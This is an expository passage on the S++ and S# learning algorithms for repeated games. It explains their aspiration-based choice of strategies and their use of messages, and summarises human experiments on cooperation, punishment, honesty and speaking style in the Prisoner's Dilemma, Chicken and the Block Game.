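These experts cover many well-known strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trigger strategies include a form of generous tit for tat and strategies that resemble Bully, and one of the followers always cooperates. The learner soon learns to always defect against a partner who always cooperates. Crandall also proves that reducing the game to such a set preserves some of its important properties. S++ can still guarantee its maximin value, and each trigger strategy is one half of a Nash equilibrium. The learner eventually finds a best response to a partner whose behaviour depends only on the current state. The proofs show only that good strategies are available, so how well S++ does depends heavily on the rule for choosing among them.

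### The selection rule

S++ chooses experts by aspiration learning. Its aspiration level *α* is the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. Play proceeds in short blocks of rounds called epochs:

1. S++ computes each expert's potential, the highest average payoff that it can expect from that expert.
2. It keeps only the experts whose potential is at least *α*.
3. It picks one of these and follows it for *m* rounds.
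4. It sets *α* to *λ*ᵐ*α* + (1 − *λ*ᵐ)*R*, where *R* is its average payoff over those *m* rounds and the learning rate *λ* lies between 0 and 1. It then starts again from step 1.

The potential of a trigger strategy is what S++ earns if the partner accepts the offer. In the 2014 version, a follower has the same potential while the partner's recent moves fit the compromise, and zero potential otherwise. The learner's potential is the estimated payoff of its best reply. The aspiration level starts at the highest potential of any expert, so S++ begins with the most favourable deals and considers others only after those have failed.

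Step 3 uses satisficing, which means staying with an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. In Crandall's rule, S++ keeps its current expert with probability

min(1, (*R*/*α*)ᵐ)

and otherwise draws one at random from the experts that passed step 2. If the expert has earned at least the aspiration level, S++ always keeps it. The further the payoff falls short, the more likely a new draw becomes. An epoch in this version ends when a combination of moves occurs for the second time, so it usually lasts between one and four rounds in a game with two actions each.

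Suppose that *α* is 4 in the 0-1-3-5 game. Of the five compromises, only the one worth (4, 1.5) gives S++ enough. It requires the partner to cooperate in every round while S++ defects in every second one. The partner refuses, both players defect, and S++ earns *R* = 1. With *λ*ᵐ = 0.9 and epochs of one round, the next four epochs look like this:

| Epoch | New value of *α* | Chance of keeping the expert | Fair offer (3) allowed? |
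|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.70 | 27% | No |
| 2 | 3.43 | 29% | No |
| 3 | 3.19 | 31% | No |
| 4 | 2.97 | 34% | Yes |

Up to the fourth epoch, S++ can't select the fair strategy, even by a random draw. After that it can, and if the partner then cooperates, S++ earns 3, which is more than 2.97, so it keeps the expert with certainty. The aspiration level rises towards 3 without passing it, and the fair strategy remains allowed. Crandall and colleagues call the resulting behaviour loyalty. Once two players had cooperated for two rounds in a row, their algorithm rarely deviated. Many people did deviate, and they almost always earned less as a result.

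However, a single defection by the partner can easily make S++ abandon the fair strategy. The defection and the two rounds of punishment that follow give S++ payoffs of 0, 1 and 1. Under the 2014 rule, these three rounds form one epoch with an average payoff of 0.67, and S++ has only about a 1% chance of keeping the fair strategy. Otherwise, it draws again from all the allowed experts, including the one with the unequal deal. The trigger strategy is designed to forgive after two rounds, but S++ may have switched to a different expert by then.

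How fast *α* falls depends on the learning rate. Crandall used *λ* = 0.99 in his simulations, and at that rate *α* would take 41 rounds of mutual defection to fall from 4 to below 3. Payoffs vary more in real games, but with a slow rate, most of a 50-round game can pass before S++ considers an even split.

The 2014 version has two further safeguards. If the learner's past results are at least as good as those of every other allowed expert, S++ uses the learner. If total payoffs fall too far below what the maximin value would have given, S++ switches to the maximin strategy. Crandall set this limit at 100 units, in games whose highest payoff per round is 1. The second safeguard can therefore protect S++ in a game of thousands of rounds, but could never take effect in a 50-round game with a person.

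### What pruning achieves

Step 2, which Crandall calls pruning, is the main difference between S++ and the older algorithm S. To test it, he added pruning and the two safeguards to S and to three other algorithms that choose among experts, including Exp3. He measured the effect by disappointment, which compares the algorithm's payoff with what its best single expert would have earned if used from the start.

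After 1,000 rounds, in ten games against twelve partners, all four algorithms with pruning had an average disappointment below 0.05 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Without pruning, all four did substantially worse. The safeguards usually added little. Crandall attributes the benefit of pruning to the early rounds, when the original algorithms try one poor expert after another. This lowers their payoff, and the frequent changes make their behaviour incoherent to the partner, who cannot learn to coordinate with them.

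This consistency matters most when the partner is able to learn. In Chicken, the highest payoff comes from insisting until the partner gives in. A learning partner gives in only after many rounds in which insisting back earns nothing, and both players score poorly in those rounds. An algorithm that judges experts by early results will therefore abandon the insisting expert too soon. In one case in Crandall's simulations, the best expert over the first 100 rounds was not the best over 1,000. S++ prunes the milder experts while its aspiration level is high, so it keeps insisting for longer. Crandall and colleagues found that S++ taught one model-based learner to yield in this way, while S, which does not prune, did not do so consistently.

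The same persistence is a disadvantage against a partner that cannot be taught, such as Bully, which never changes its offer. The best response to Bully is to accept a low payoff. One of the four algorithms did better against it without pruning over the first 100 rounds, because the pruned version had to wait for its aspiration level to fall. Crandall proves that, in the long run, pruning will not exclude the best expert if the algorithm keeps earning less than that expert's potential. The proof requires that potentials are never underestimated and that the threshold is the lowest aspiration level so far. His implementation uses the current level instead, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it, although he observed similar results with both.

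Having several compromises available also protects S++ against mistakes about what its partner wants. Crandall ran tournaments in which each program saw the other's payoffs with random errors. The errors considerably hurt programs that relied on one precomputed equilibrium but only slightly affected S++. This matters when S++ plays with people, whose real preferences may differ from the amounts in the payoff matrix.

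In his work on stochastic games, Crandall compared ten algorithms in the electricity game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with several states, and the Block Game. The following table gives the average payoff per round for four of them over 500 rounds, across all partners:

| Algorithm | Electricity game | Prisoner's Dilemma with states | Block Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 24.4 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
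| Exp3 with the same experts | 19.4 | 9.6 | 17.7 |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | 21.2 | 9.8 | 20.8 |
| Precomputed fair equilibrium | 19.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

S++ had the highest average payoff in each game. Exp3 chose from the same experts but earned much less, because after 500 rounds it still divided its time fairly evenly among them. Munoz de Cote's algorithm (last row), which computes a fair equilibrium in advance, did slightly better than S++ in self-play, where it could start cooperating at once, but did poorly against weak algorithms that did not play their part of the equilibrium. Over the first 50 rounds, though, counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from computer poker, had the highest average in all three games. It plays simple solutions that are easy to reach, while S++ uses those rounds to try for better ones.

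### S++ with people who cannot talk

Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, ran the first comparison with people. Their 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and two games with three actions each, Shapley's game and Chaos. Shapley's game is a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which the players do best by taking turns to win. The researchers designed Chaos so that no action looks obviously right. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds. Participants saw all the payoffs but did not know whether their partner was a person, S++, a model-based learner or a program similar to tit for tat. They earned between $5 and $15, depending on their results.

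Overall, S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with each other, and the model-based learner earned less. In self-play, S++ did better than pairs of people in every game except Chicken, where each copy started with a bullying strategy and some pairs had still not settled into both yielding after 50 rounds. Pairs of people did not steadily improve as the games went on, and they often failed to find a compromise.

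Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that people could no longer count on being better than machines in such games. They had compared payoffs, but players can earn equal payoffs without cooperating. In 2018, Crandall and colleagues reported the share of cooperative rounds in a study with the same kinds of partner, four repeated games and a little over 50 rounds per game. S++ and a person reached the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30% of rounds, while copies of S++ learned to cooperate with each other. The two papers share several authors and may well describe the same experiment.

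Human pairs also failed to cooperate consistently. According to the preprint, S++ cooperated with people as often as people did with each other. In the final study of the 2018 paper, 66 people played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Again, neither pairs of people nor pairs of a person and S++ cooperated often without messages. Two copies of S++ that could not exchange messages cooperated about as often as two people who could.

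### Why success in self-play did not carry over

A slow learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because copies of S++ cooperated in games of the same length. Two copies have the advantage over a person and a program of computing the same short list of compromises. Both also start with high aspirations, which fall together when neither gives way, and both stay with a fair deal once they reach it. A person may have a different list in mind and may not recognise taking turns as an offer. People also sometimes defect after cooperation has begun, which can make S++ start a new search.

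Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, found a more specific difference between people and the algorithm in a version of the Block Game. Taking turns at collecting the best set gives a higher payoff there than dividing the blocks evenly, but each player must trust the other to reciprocate. None of ten silent human pairs took turns, and they mostly settled on the even division. Copies of the algorithm playing each other often learned to take turns and almost never divided the blocks evenly, though one copy bullied the other more often than happened between people.

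Pruning explains the algorithm's side of this. With the point values of the Block Game, taking turns is worth 25 per round and an even division 18, so S++ rules out the even division as long as its aspiration level is above 18. Games in this study lasted only 15 rounds, and at a learning rate of 0.99, earning nothing in all of them would reduce an aspiration level of 25 only to 21.5. When people offer the safe, even division, the algorithm therefore will not consider it and instead tries to take turns or to get the best set every time.

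When the same algorithm controlled a robot that gave no signals, it and its human partner cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. Three of the twelve participants took turns with it for two rounds or more. Participants could see that they were playing against a robot and were allowed to speak to it, and either fact might have affected the result.

Whiting and colleagues therefore ran another test with ten participants, who each sat opposite a person secretly making the algorithm's moves. The outcomes were similar to those with the silent robot. Fights, in which both players lose money, were significantly more common than between two ordinary participants. The difference in cooperation was less certain (*p* = 0.087), and the samples were small. Still, people had trouble with the algorithm even when they thought they were playing a person, which suggests its strategy was the main problem.

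Participants earned about half as much with the algorithm as with another person. The algorithm still earned about as much as a human player in its place, because it often got the best set by bullying. An evaluation based only on the algorithm's payoffs would not have shown that its partners earned less.

In the earlier experiments, by contrast, S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other. The difference may be due to the games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only safe and fair fallback for silent players who give up on mutual cooperation is mutual defection, so pairs of people often did badly too. The Block Game has a good fallback, which people found without talking, but S++ passed over it in search of something better.

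## S#: how an algorithm makes and answers proposals

S++ cannot explain its moves. A person who sees it defect in every second round can't tell whether it is offering a deal, punishing an earlier defection or trying something out. Crandall and colleagues therefore extended it into S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which exchanges messages with its partner at the start of each round. Its messages describe what its current expert is doing, and it considers the partner's proposals when it chooses an expert. In a game without messages, S# and S++ are identical.

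### Strategies that people recognise

Most learning algorithms have no plan they could put into words. The Q-learner traced earlier came to prefer defecting after mutual cooperation because one entry in its table was 50 and another was 0. It could send those numbers to its partner, but they don't contain an offer or a threat.

The experts of S++ are easier to describe because they follow ideas that people use with each other. In a trigger strategy, a player offers a compromise, expects the partner to keep to it, punishes a departure and then forgives. The compromise either treats the players alike or favours one of them, so words like "fair" apply to it. S# can also judge how well things are going by comparing its payoffs with its aspiration level.

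Crandall and colleagues built the messages on these ideas because they don't depend on the payoffs of a particular game. A threat of punishment means the same in Chicken as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so S# can send messages in games its designers never considered. They also wanted messages that people would understand and that matched what S# does.

### Speaking

S# computes a finite-state machine for each expert, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. S# uses a type called a Mealy machine, in which each message depends on both the current state and the latest event.

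For a trigger strategy that offers a single repeated outcome, the machine has nine states, numbered *s*₀ to *s*₈. It works roughly as follows:

| State | Event | Message | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (*s*₀) | The expert takes over | The offer, with a threat of punishment | Expecting |
| Expecting (*s*₁ to *s*₆) | The partner keeps to the offer | Praise | Expecting |
| Expecting | The partner departs from the offer but gains nothing | Complaint | Expecting |
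| Expecting | The partner departs from the offer and profits | Complaint and notice of punishment | Punishing |
| Punishing (*s*₇) | The partner is not yet worse off than under the offer | Pleasure at the partner's loss | Punishing |
| Punishing | The partner is now worse off than under the offer | Forgiveness | Forgiven |
| Forgiven (*s*₈) | Play resumes | The offer again | Expecting |

The machine treats defecting and profiting as separate events because a partner can depart from the offer without profiting. In the Alternator Game, a partner who tries for the 100 out of turn leaves both players with nothing. S# complains, but there is no gain for a punishment to cancel. Followers never punish, so their machines have no punishing or forgiven states.

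S# and the human players chose their messages from the same menu of 19 phrases. One phrase, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, is "Do as I say, or I'll punish you". Others announce a change of strategy or ask the partner for another chance. Oudah and colleagues later rewrote the menu in several styles, with 15 categories of message. They gave most categories several wordings, which S# uses in turn, because a partner who kept getting the same sentence would soon realise it came from a program.

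### An exchange in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The plainest of these styles makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose that S# offers mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 60, 20, 100 and 0, and that the partner defects in round 2 and again while S# is punishing it:

| Round | State | Message from S# before the move | S#, partner | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Proposal to cooperate in every round; "listen or be punished" | C, C | 60, 60 |
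| 2 | Expecting | None | C, D | 0, 100 |
| 3 | Punishing | "that was not what I expected"; "I will punish u for this" | D, D | 20, 20 |
| 4 | Punishing | "I punished u" | D, D | 20, 20 |
| 5 | Forgiven | "I am done punishing u"; the proposal again | C, C | 60, 60 |

S# sends nothing in round 2 because this style leaves out praise. The punishment lasts two rounds, as in the previous section's example, because the partner resists it.

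The messages tell the partner why S# is defecting, but not how long the punishment will last or that cooperating in round 3 would have ended it a round earlier. A more courteous style adds that the players can return to cooperating afterwards.

The exchange also depends on S# keeping the same expert throughout. After such a poor run of payoffs, the selection rule may replace the expert, and the new expert makes its own proposal. S# can announce the change with a message such as "I am going to explore other options". A proposal to "always" play an outcome therefore describes the current expert's plan and does not commit S# to keeping that expert.

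### Listening

S# does not interpret ordinary language. In the study by Oudah and colleagues, participants could write up to 30 messages of their own per game but had to use set forms for proposals. A player could propose playing one outcome in every round, alternating between two outcomes, or playing a particular outcome in the next round. S# compares the proposed sequence of moves with the offer behind each trigger strategy and follower. If the two match, that expert is congruent with the proposal.

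S++ considers every expert whose potential is at least the aspiration level *α*. S# applies the same test, but only to congruent experts:

*E*(*t*) = {experts in *E*cong(*t*) whose potential is at least *α*(*t*)}

Here *E*cong(*t*) is the set of experts congruent with the partner's most recent proposal. If no expert passes both tests, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would. In either case, S# uses the satisficing rule to make the final choice.

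Take the 0-1-3-5 Prisoner's Dilemma and three compromises from the previous section. Whether S# will consider a proposal depends on its aspiration level at the time:

| Partner's proposal | Payoffs (S#, partner) | *α* = 3.4 | *α* = 2.9 | *α* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S# defects in every second round | 4, 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The partner defects in every second round | 1.5, 4 | No | No | Yes |

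Suppose the partner proposes mutual cooperation when *α* is 2.9. Without the proposal, S# might draw an expert that demands the unequal deal worth 4, because that expert also passes the aspiration test. The proposal leaves only two of the compromise experts, the trigger strategy and the follower that offer mutual cooperation. Both start by cooperating, so the players can reach the fair outcome without further search.

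At *α* = 3.4, the same proposal has no effect on the choice. Both congruent experts have a potential of 3, which is below *α*, so the set is empty and S# falls back on the experts that demand more. Proposals can help S# find a deal it is ready to accept, but they cannot lower *α*, which changes only in response to payoffs. In the previous section's example, *α* fell below 3 after four rounds of mutual defection, and it would have taken just as long if the partner had proposed mutual cooperation from the start.

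Because the players send their messages at the same time, S# cannot reply to a proposal in words until the next round. The menu of messages by Oudah and colleagues includes one acceptance and two kinds of rejection, one for partners that S# does not trust and one for proposals that seem unfair. If S# turned down an even split because it still aspired to more, the rejection would presumably be of the second kind, and the courteous style would tell the partner that "a fairer proposal would work to your benefit", even though the proposal gave both players the same payoff.

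### When the partner does not keep its word

A dishonest partner can exploit S#'s willingness to listen. Crandall and colleagues describe one who keeps proposing mutual cooperation in the 0-1-3-5 game and then defects. Once *α* is at or below 3, S# accepts the proposal, cooperates and gets 0 while the partner gets 5. These low payoffs reduce S#'s aspiration level further, so the same false proposal continues to pass the test.

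To limit what a partner can gain from false proposals, S# considers the partner's proposals less often the more the partner has failed to carry them out. When S# ignores a proposal, it chooses from all the experts that meet its aspiration level, so a false proposal no longer narrows the choice. The partner can still gain from its first few lies, or build trust by keeping promises before breaking one. The trigger strategies provide some protection in these cases because they punish a profitable defection whatever the partner has said.

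The difficulty of setting the right level of trust is clearer in EEE#, a second talking algorithm that Oudah and colleagues built from the same experts. EEE# usually follows the expert with the highest estimated payoff. If an expert is congruent with the partner's latest proposal, EEE# estimates its value as

*w* × (payoff that the proposal promises) + (1 − *w*) × (estimate from past results), with *w* = 1/(1 + *n*/9),

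where *n* is the number of rounds in which it has already followed that expert. It relies entirely on the promise at first and gives more weight to experience later. Suppose that the promise is worth 60 and the partner always breaks it, so an expert that always cooperates earns nothing. The estimate is then 60*w*. It stays above 20, the payoff that defection guarantees, until EEE# has followed the expert for 18 rounds, more than a third of a 50-round game. A rule that lost trust faster would lose less to such a partner but would also give up sooner on one who had broken a promise by mistake.

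Neither approach protects against a partner who proposes an unfair deal and keeps to it. Suppose the partner insists on defecting in every second round, which gives S# an average of 1.5 per round, and both players defect until S# agrees. With *λ*ᵐ = 0.9 and epochs of one round, the aspiration level falls from 4 to below 1.5 after 18 rounds. S# would now also accept mutual cooperation, but the partner's proposal limits the choice to the experts that offer the unfair deal. Since the partner keeps its word, S# continues to take its proposals into account.

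By holding out, the partner gives up the mutual cooperation it could have had from round 5 and loses 2 points in each of the next 14 rounds, or 28 in total. It then gains 1 point per round compared with the fair deal and breaks even in round 46, so it would gain very little in a 50-round game. A slower learning rate would make the standoff last longer, so the main protection here is the slow fall of the aspiration level rather than the listening rule.

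### When the partner ignores proposals

Speaking honestly also carries a risk, because the partner reads the messages before it chooses its move. If S# announces that it will cooperate, the partner knows that it can defect and earn 100 instead of 60. A trigger strategy punishes the partner for this afterwards, but a follower strategy does not. An exploitative partner can also use the message of forgiveness to learn when S# will cooperate again.

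S# therefore sends fewer messages when its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues add that people often use silence to punish others or to show displeasure. Oudah and colleagues give a formula for EEE#, which generates its messages in the same way as S#. If the partner has failed to follow *b* proposals so far, the chance of speaking is

1 − 0.1*b*, for *b* from 0 to 9.

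The chance that S# sends a message is 70% after three ignored proposals and 10% after nine. An exploiter loses its advance notice of the algorithm's moves but can still look for patterns in them. It also receives nearly all the messages during its first few defections.

This safeguard can also harm a partner who means well. The count *b* never goes down during a game, so someone who misunderstood five early proposals but has followed every one since will still miss about half of the messages for the rest of the game. A partner who is still confused loses the explanations when they would be most useful, while S# continues to punish without saying why, as S++ does.

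### Plans that are too long to spell out

In a matrix game, S# can name the moves in its plan. In a game with many states, a plan may specify a move for every possible situation, and people would not normally communicate it that way. S# then describes only how the plan divides the payoffs, and the partner has to work out the moves. S# calls a plan with similar payoffs "fair" or "cooperative", and for an unequal plan it says "I get the higher payoff" or "you get the higher payoff". The rest of the finite-state machine, including the threats, complaints and forgiveness, stays the same.

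S# also interprets the partner's proposals less exactly. If the partner proposes to be fair or to cooperate, S# looks for experts whose payoffs are close to the Nash bargaining solution, because it can no longer compare two sequences of moves.

These descriptions leave out information that the players need. In the Block Game, for example, dividing the blocks equally and taking turns at the best set are both fair. Silent pairs of people in the study by Whiting and colleagues mostly chose the equal division, so a person who proposes to be fair may well mean an equal division. S# would match the proposal with taking turns, because that is the bargaining solution. The players would then accept the same proposal but clash when they picked blocks. S# could also count the person's moves as a broken promise and give less weight to their later proposals, even though the person did what they had proposed.

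"I get the higher payoff" is vague in a different way because it could mean a split of 40 and 10 or a much smaller difference, and it leaves out whether the other player will have a turn in the next round. The partner also may not know which block to leave alone to avoid the threatened punishment.

The word "fair" has two meanings within S#. In its own messages it refers to similar payoffs, but in the partner's messages it refers to the bargaining solution. These usually coincide when the players are in the same position, but they might not in a game with many states and payoffs like those of Endless, where the bargaining solution pays 67 and 100.

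### Plans and tone

S# usually does what it has announced, because it generates its messages from the state of the expert that controls its moves. A proposal names the outcome that the expert is aiming for, and S# announces a punishment before carrying it out. But the finite-state machine determines only what S# reports, while the designers choose the words and can add praise, sympathy or insults that correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

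Oudah and colleagues varied the wording of S#'s messages without changing the algorithm. One style follows the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, another insults the partner, and a third states facts without emotion. After the same punishment, the first may say "I'm really sorry I had to do that", the second "in your face" and the third "I punished u". All three correctly report what happened, but the apology and the taunt are there only for effect, as is the pleasure that the original S# expresses while punishing someone.

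S#'s tone can also mislead its partner about what it plans to do. The courteous style opens the game by asking what the partner considers fair, but S# starts with a high aspiration level, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would at first reject an even split.

Oudah and colleagues also built versions of S# that could not communicate plans, to find out how much depends on tone alone. These versions made no proposals, ignored the partner's proposals and did not announce punishments. They could still thank the partner, complain, apologise and appeal for cooperation in general terms. Someone playing with the courteous version would receive many friendly messages but have to work out from its moves which deal it was offering.

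## Experiments on talk between people and S#

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which people played with their algorithms, with 220 participants and 472 repeated games in total. In the first, where nobody could send messages, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. The second used the Block Game and an early version of S#. The third tested the complete S# and provided most of the evidence that talk makes a difference.

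### The final study

In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma through a computer interface that hid whether the partner was a person or a program. In some conditions both players could send messages at the start of each round, and in others neither could. S# without messages is the same algorithm as S++, so any difference between the conditions with and without messages comes from the talk.

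People had to choose from the same menu of 19 messages as S#, which let them propose, threaten or forgive. This made the comparison even, but it also stopped people from giving reasons or working out the payoffs together, so two people would probably have done better talking freely.

Messages doubled the share of rounds that ended in mutual cooperation, both for two people and for a person with S#. The results for the three kinds of pair were roughly as follows:

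| Pair | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Cooperation infrequent | About twice as much |
| A person and S# | Cooperation infrequent | About twice as much |
| Two copies of S# | About as much as the other pairs reached with messages | Far more consistent than the other pairs |

Talk also made cooperation start sooner. Crandall and colleagues counted how many rounds a pair needed before it had cooperated twice in a row, and both people and S# needed fewer rounds when they could send messages. In a short game, this directly increases the number of cooperative rounds.

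S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Even so, participants rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages. They also thought S# was human about as often as they thought an actual human was.

These last findings are failures to detect a difference, and in a study of this size that is weak evidence that none exists. For some comparisons, Crandall and colleagues had 36 pairs of each kind that included a person, an average of twelve per game. If about half the pairs in each group cooperate, the difference between two groups of 36 has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The study therefore makes it unlikely that S# is a far worse partner than a person, but a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

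The range of games is also narrow. Crandall and colleagues count five repeated games in which they tested S# with people, whereas they tested S++ with other programs in 144 types of game. They chose the five to represent different kinds of conflict, and they say the results give them "some confidence" about other games.

### Loyalty and honesty

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, although both kinds of pair could send the same messages. Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap to two human habits. The first is disloyalty. Many people deviated after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, while S# seldom did.

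The second habit is breaking promises. A sizable portion of the participants broke some of the commitments they made in their messages, while S# usually did what it had proposed. Crandall and colleagues note that people had behaved this way with each other before, and cite an experiment in which participants announced their intended action but errors sometimes changed the action they had chosen. *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) describes that experiment. Its participants could break their word by accident because of these errors. The games with S# had no such errors, so people who broke their word did so deliberately, apart from slips.

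A single deviation can prevent many rounds of cooperation. Suppose two people cooperate in rounds 9 and 10 of a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma, but one defects in round 11 and sets off retaliation that lasts until the end. If that player had stayed loyal, the pair could have cooperated for the remaining 40 rounds.

Crandall and colleagues used this idea to estimate how often human pairs would have cooperated if both players had stayed loyal and kept their promises, as S# did. The estimate was close to the level that two copies of S# achieved. In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues wrote that such pairs "would have" done nearly as well. In the published paper, they changed this to "could have" and added the condition that all other behaviour stays the same.

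That condition is a strong one, similar to the assumption behind regret, which holds the partner's moves fixed while the player's own moves change. Someone who made a promise in order to exploit the partner might not have made it if bound to keep it. The estimate would then be too high, because it counts cooperation that followed from that promise. But people might also have trusted their partners sooner if they had seen them keep their word, and the estimate would then be too low.

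The mixed pairs offer a rough check, since one of the two players was already loyal and mostly honest. If loyalty and honesty explained the whole gap, mixed pairs should have cooperated more often than pairs of people and less often than pairs of S#. In fact, they cooperated about as often as pairs of people. The samples may be too small to show the difference. S#'s demanding opening offers and threats may also have offset some of what it gained through loyalty.

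### Speaking without listening in the Block Game

In the Block Game, Crandall and colleagues used a version of S# called S#-. It generated messages the same way the complete S# does, but its partner's proposals did not affect which expert it chose.

Talk substantially raised the payoffs of S#- with human partners, as it did for people playing with each other. S++ had not usually managed to cooperate with people in such games. Talk helped even though S#- could describe its plans only in the vague terms that S# uses for games with many states.

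This result shows that a program can gain from talk without understanding anything its partner says. However, it comes from S#-, an early version, rather than the complete S#. The main text of the preprint attributes the result to S#, and only a figure caption mentions the early version. Crandall and colleagues report that the inability to respond to messages held S#- back.

### Two behaviours and four speaking styles

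The final study compared S# with and without messages but could not show which features of the messages mattered. Oudah and colleagues investigated this by pairing the behaviours of S# and EEE# with each of four speaking styles. The two algorithms choose among the same experts by different rules. Three of the styles were the courteous, insulting and factual ones described in the previous section. In the fourth, the algorithm considered the partner's proposals but sent no messages.

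The 96 participants were volunteers at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, with an average age of about 27. Each played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Alternator Game and Endless, always in that order. Half played only with S# and the other half only with EEE#, and each participant met a different speaking style in each game. Each combination of algorithm and style was used 12 times in each of the four games, or 48 times in total. Participants typically earned between $15 and $25, depending on their results.

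Oudah and colleagues told participants that a partner could be a robot or a human. They also recruited people in groups of four and seated them out of each other's sight, so that a human partner would seem possible. Every partner was actually an algorithm, so the study compares the eight algorithms with each other but not with a person.

The researchers measured an algorithm's influence by its partner's cooperation and its own payoff. They measured how people felt about the algorithm in two ways. One was an average of eight ratings, including trustworthiness, selfishness and vengefulness. The other gave the algorithm one point if the participant wanted to play with it again and another if it was the participant's favourite of the four partners.

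#### Silence, rudeness and courtesy

All three speaking styles led to more cooperation from the partner and higher payoffs than silence did (*p* < 0.001), including the insulting style, which calls the partner names such as "selfish traitor". In that style, S# made the same proposals as in the others and still warned the partner, though crudely, that defection would have consequences. When S# was silent, the partner had to infer all of this from its moves.

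The insulting style harmed the algorithm's reputation, receiving lower ratings than the courteous and factual styles. Whether people preferred silence to insults depended on the algorithm's behaviour. They rated silent EEE# higher than insulting EEE# (*p* = 0.002), but rated silent S# no higher than insulting S#.

The courteous style thanked the partner and apologised for punishments, which the factual style did not, but the two did equally well on all four measures. Avoiding insults seems to matter more than being friendly, at least when both players can state their plans.

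#### Retaliation

S# and EEE# differed most in how they responded to exploitation. S# retaliated in the next round after 76% of exploitations, and EEE# after 27%. EEE# often accepts arrangements in which its partner earns much more than it does, while S#'s aspiration level usually rules them out.

This difference matters because, by the calculation for generous tit for tat, a partner in this Prisoner's Dilemma gains from defecting once and then returning to cooperation if the algorithm lets more than a third of defections pass. S# let 24% pass and EEE# 73%. Over the two rounds, the partner would average about 114 against S# and 144 against EEE#, compared with 120 from steady cooperation. These estimates are rough because the 24% and 73% are averages over all four games.

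When the algorithms could speak, S# earned more than EEE# in every style. It also reached mutual cooperation more often, so its advantage did not come only from bullying people into giving way. Without speech, the order reversed:

| Speaking style | More frequent mutual cooperation | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | S# | 0.017 |
| Factual | S# | 0.033 |
| Insulting | S# | 0.001 |
| Silent | EEE# | 0.021 |

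Some of these *p*-values are not very small given how many comparisons Oudah and colleagues made, but the reversal fits the other results. Silent S# and its partners reached outcomes that were neither cooperative nor clearly good for one side more often than any other combination did (*p* < 0.001). Participants also rated silent S# as less trustworthy and more of a bully than silent EEE#. People seem to accept frequent punishment much better when they know what it is for. A program that cannot explain itself may do better with a more lenient strategy.

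#### What people thought of the firmer partner

Participants earned more with EEE# than with S# (*p* < 0.001) because they could often exploit EEE# without being punished. They also rated EEE# as more likable and cooperative, and S# as more selfish and vengeful, even though S# reached mutual cooperation more often in all three speaking styles. Participants apparently based their ratings partly on how well they had done.

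These opinions did not clearly affect whom people wanted to play with. Across all styles, the two behaviours did not differ significantly in how often people chose them for another game or as their favourite (*p* = 0.232). With the courteous and factual styles, people regarded S# as highly overall as EEE#, even though its partners earned less money.

People exploited their partners more in Endless than in the other games, and considered them more selfish and vengeful. The human was always the row player, who gets 67 from mutual cooperation while the partner gets 100. These results support the earlier point that the Nash bargaining solution may not look fair to the player who gets less. But people always played Endless last of the four games, so experience or fatigue may have contributed.

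### Taking the plans out of the messages

In a second study, Oudah and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from communicating plans. They recruited 48 new volunteers at Brigham Young University in Utah, who played the same four games. Each participant played one game with the complete courteous S# and each of the other three with a version that did not communicate its plans. One of these versions was courteous, one was insulting and one was silent.

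None of the three could state plans or take account of the partner's proposals. After a defection, the courteous version might send the partner the message "did u accidentally click the wrong button?", but it would not warn of the coming punishment or explain how to end it.

The complete S# received more cooperation from its partners and earned more than each of the other versions (*p* ≤ 0.001 for every comparison). Participants also said they understood its intentions better. The courteous version without plans did no better than the silent one on any of the four main measures, so removing the plans took away most of the benefit.

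Tone still affected people's opinions, as they rated the insulting version worse than the silent or the courteous one. Oudah and colleagues also report that people most wanted to play another game with the complete S#, but in the detailed tests only its advantage over the insulting version was significant.

The second study removed several abilities at once, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Other results suggest that stating plans matters more than understanding the partner's. In the first study, the silent S# took proposals into account but still had little influence, while S#- ignored proposals in the Block Game and gained substantially from speaking. This comparison is loose because the games and participants differed.

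Both studies were also limited because the algorithms responded only to proposals in set forms. If a partner had explained an objection in ordinary words, the algorithms would not have given a relevant answer. The language models in later experiments do not have this restriction.

### A second test on a robot

No group independent of the developers of S# appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest thing to a replication is the robot study by Whiting and colleagues, whose team included Crandall and Oudah. S# chose the robot's moves in all four of the study's conditions. The robot also gave signals of some kind in three of them. In the fourth it was silent, and people and the robot cooperated in only about 25% of rounds.

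Whiting and colleagues distinguished two kinds of communication. The robot used strategy signals to state its proposals and what it expected of its partner. Personal touch signals included facial expressions, eyes that followed the partner, and remarks about the robot's feelings. The 45 participants each played 15 rounds of the Block Game with strategy signals, personal touch, both or neither. In every condition, they could speak to the robot using a fixed set of phrases, and S# took their proposals into account.

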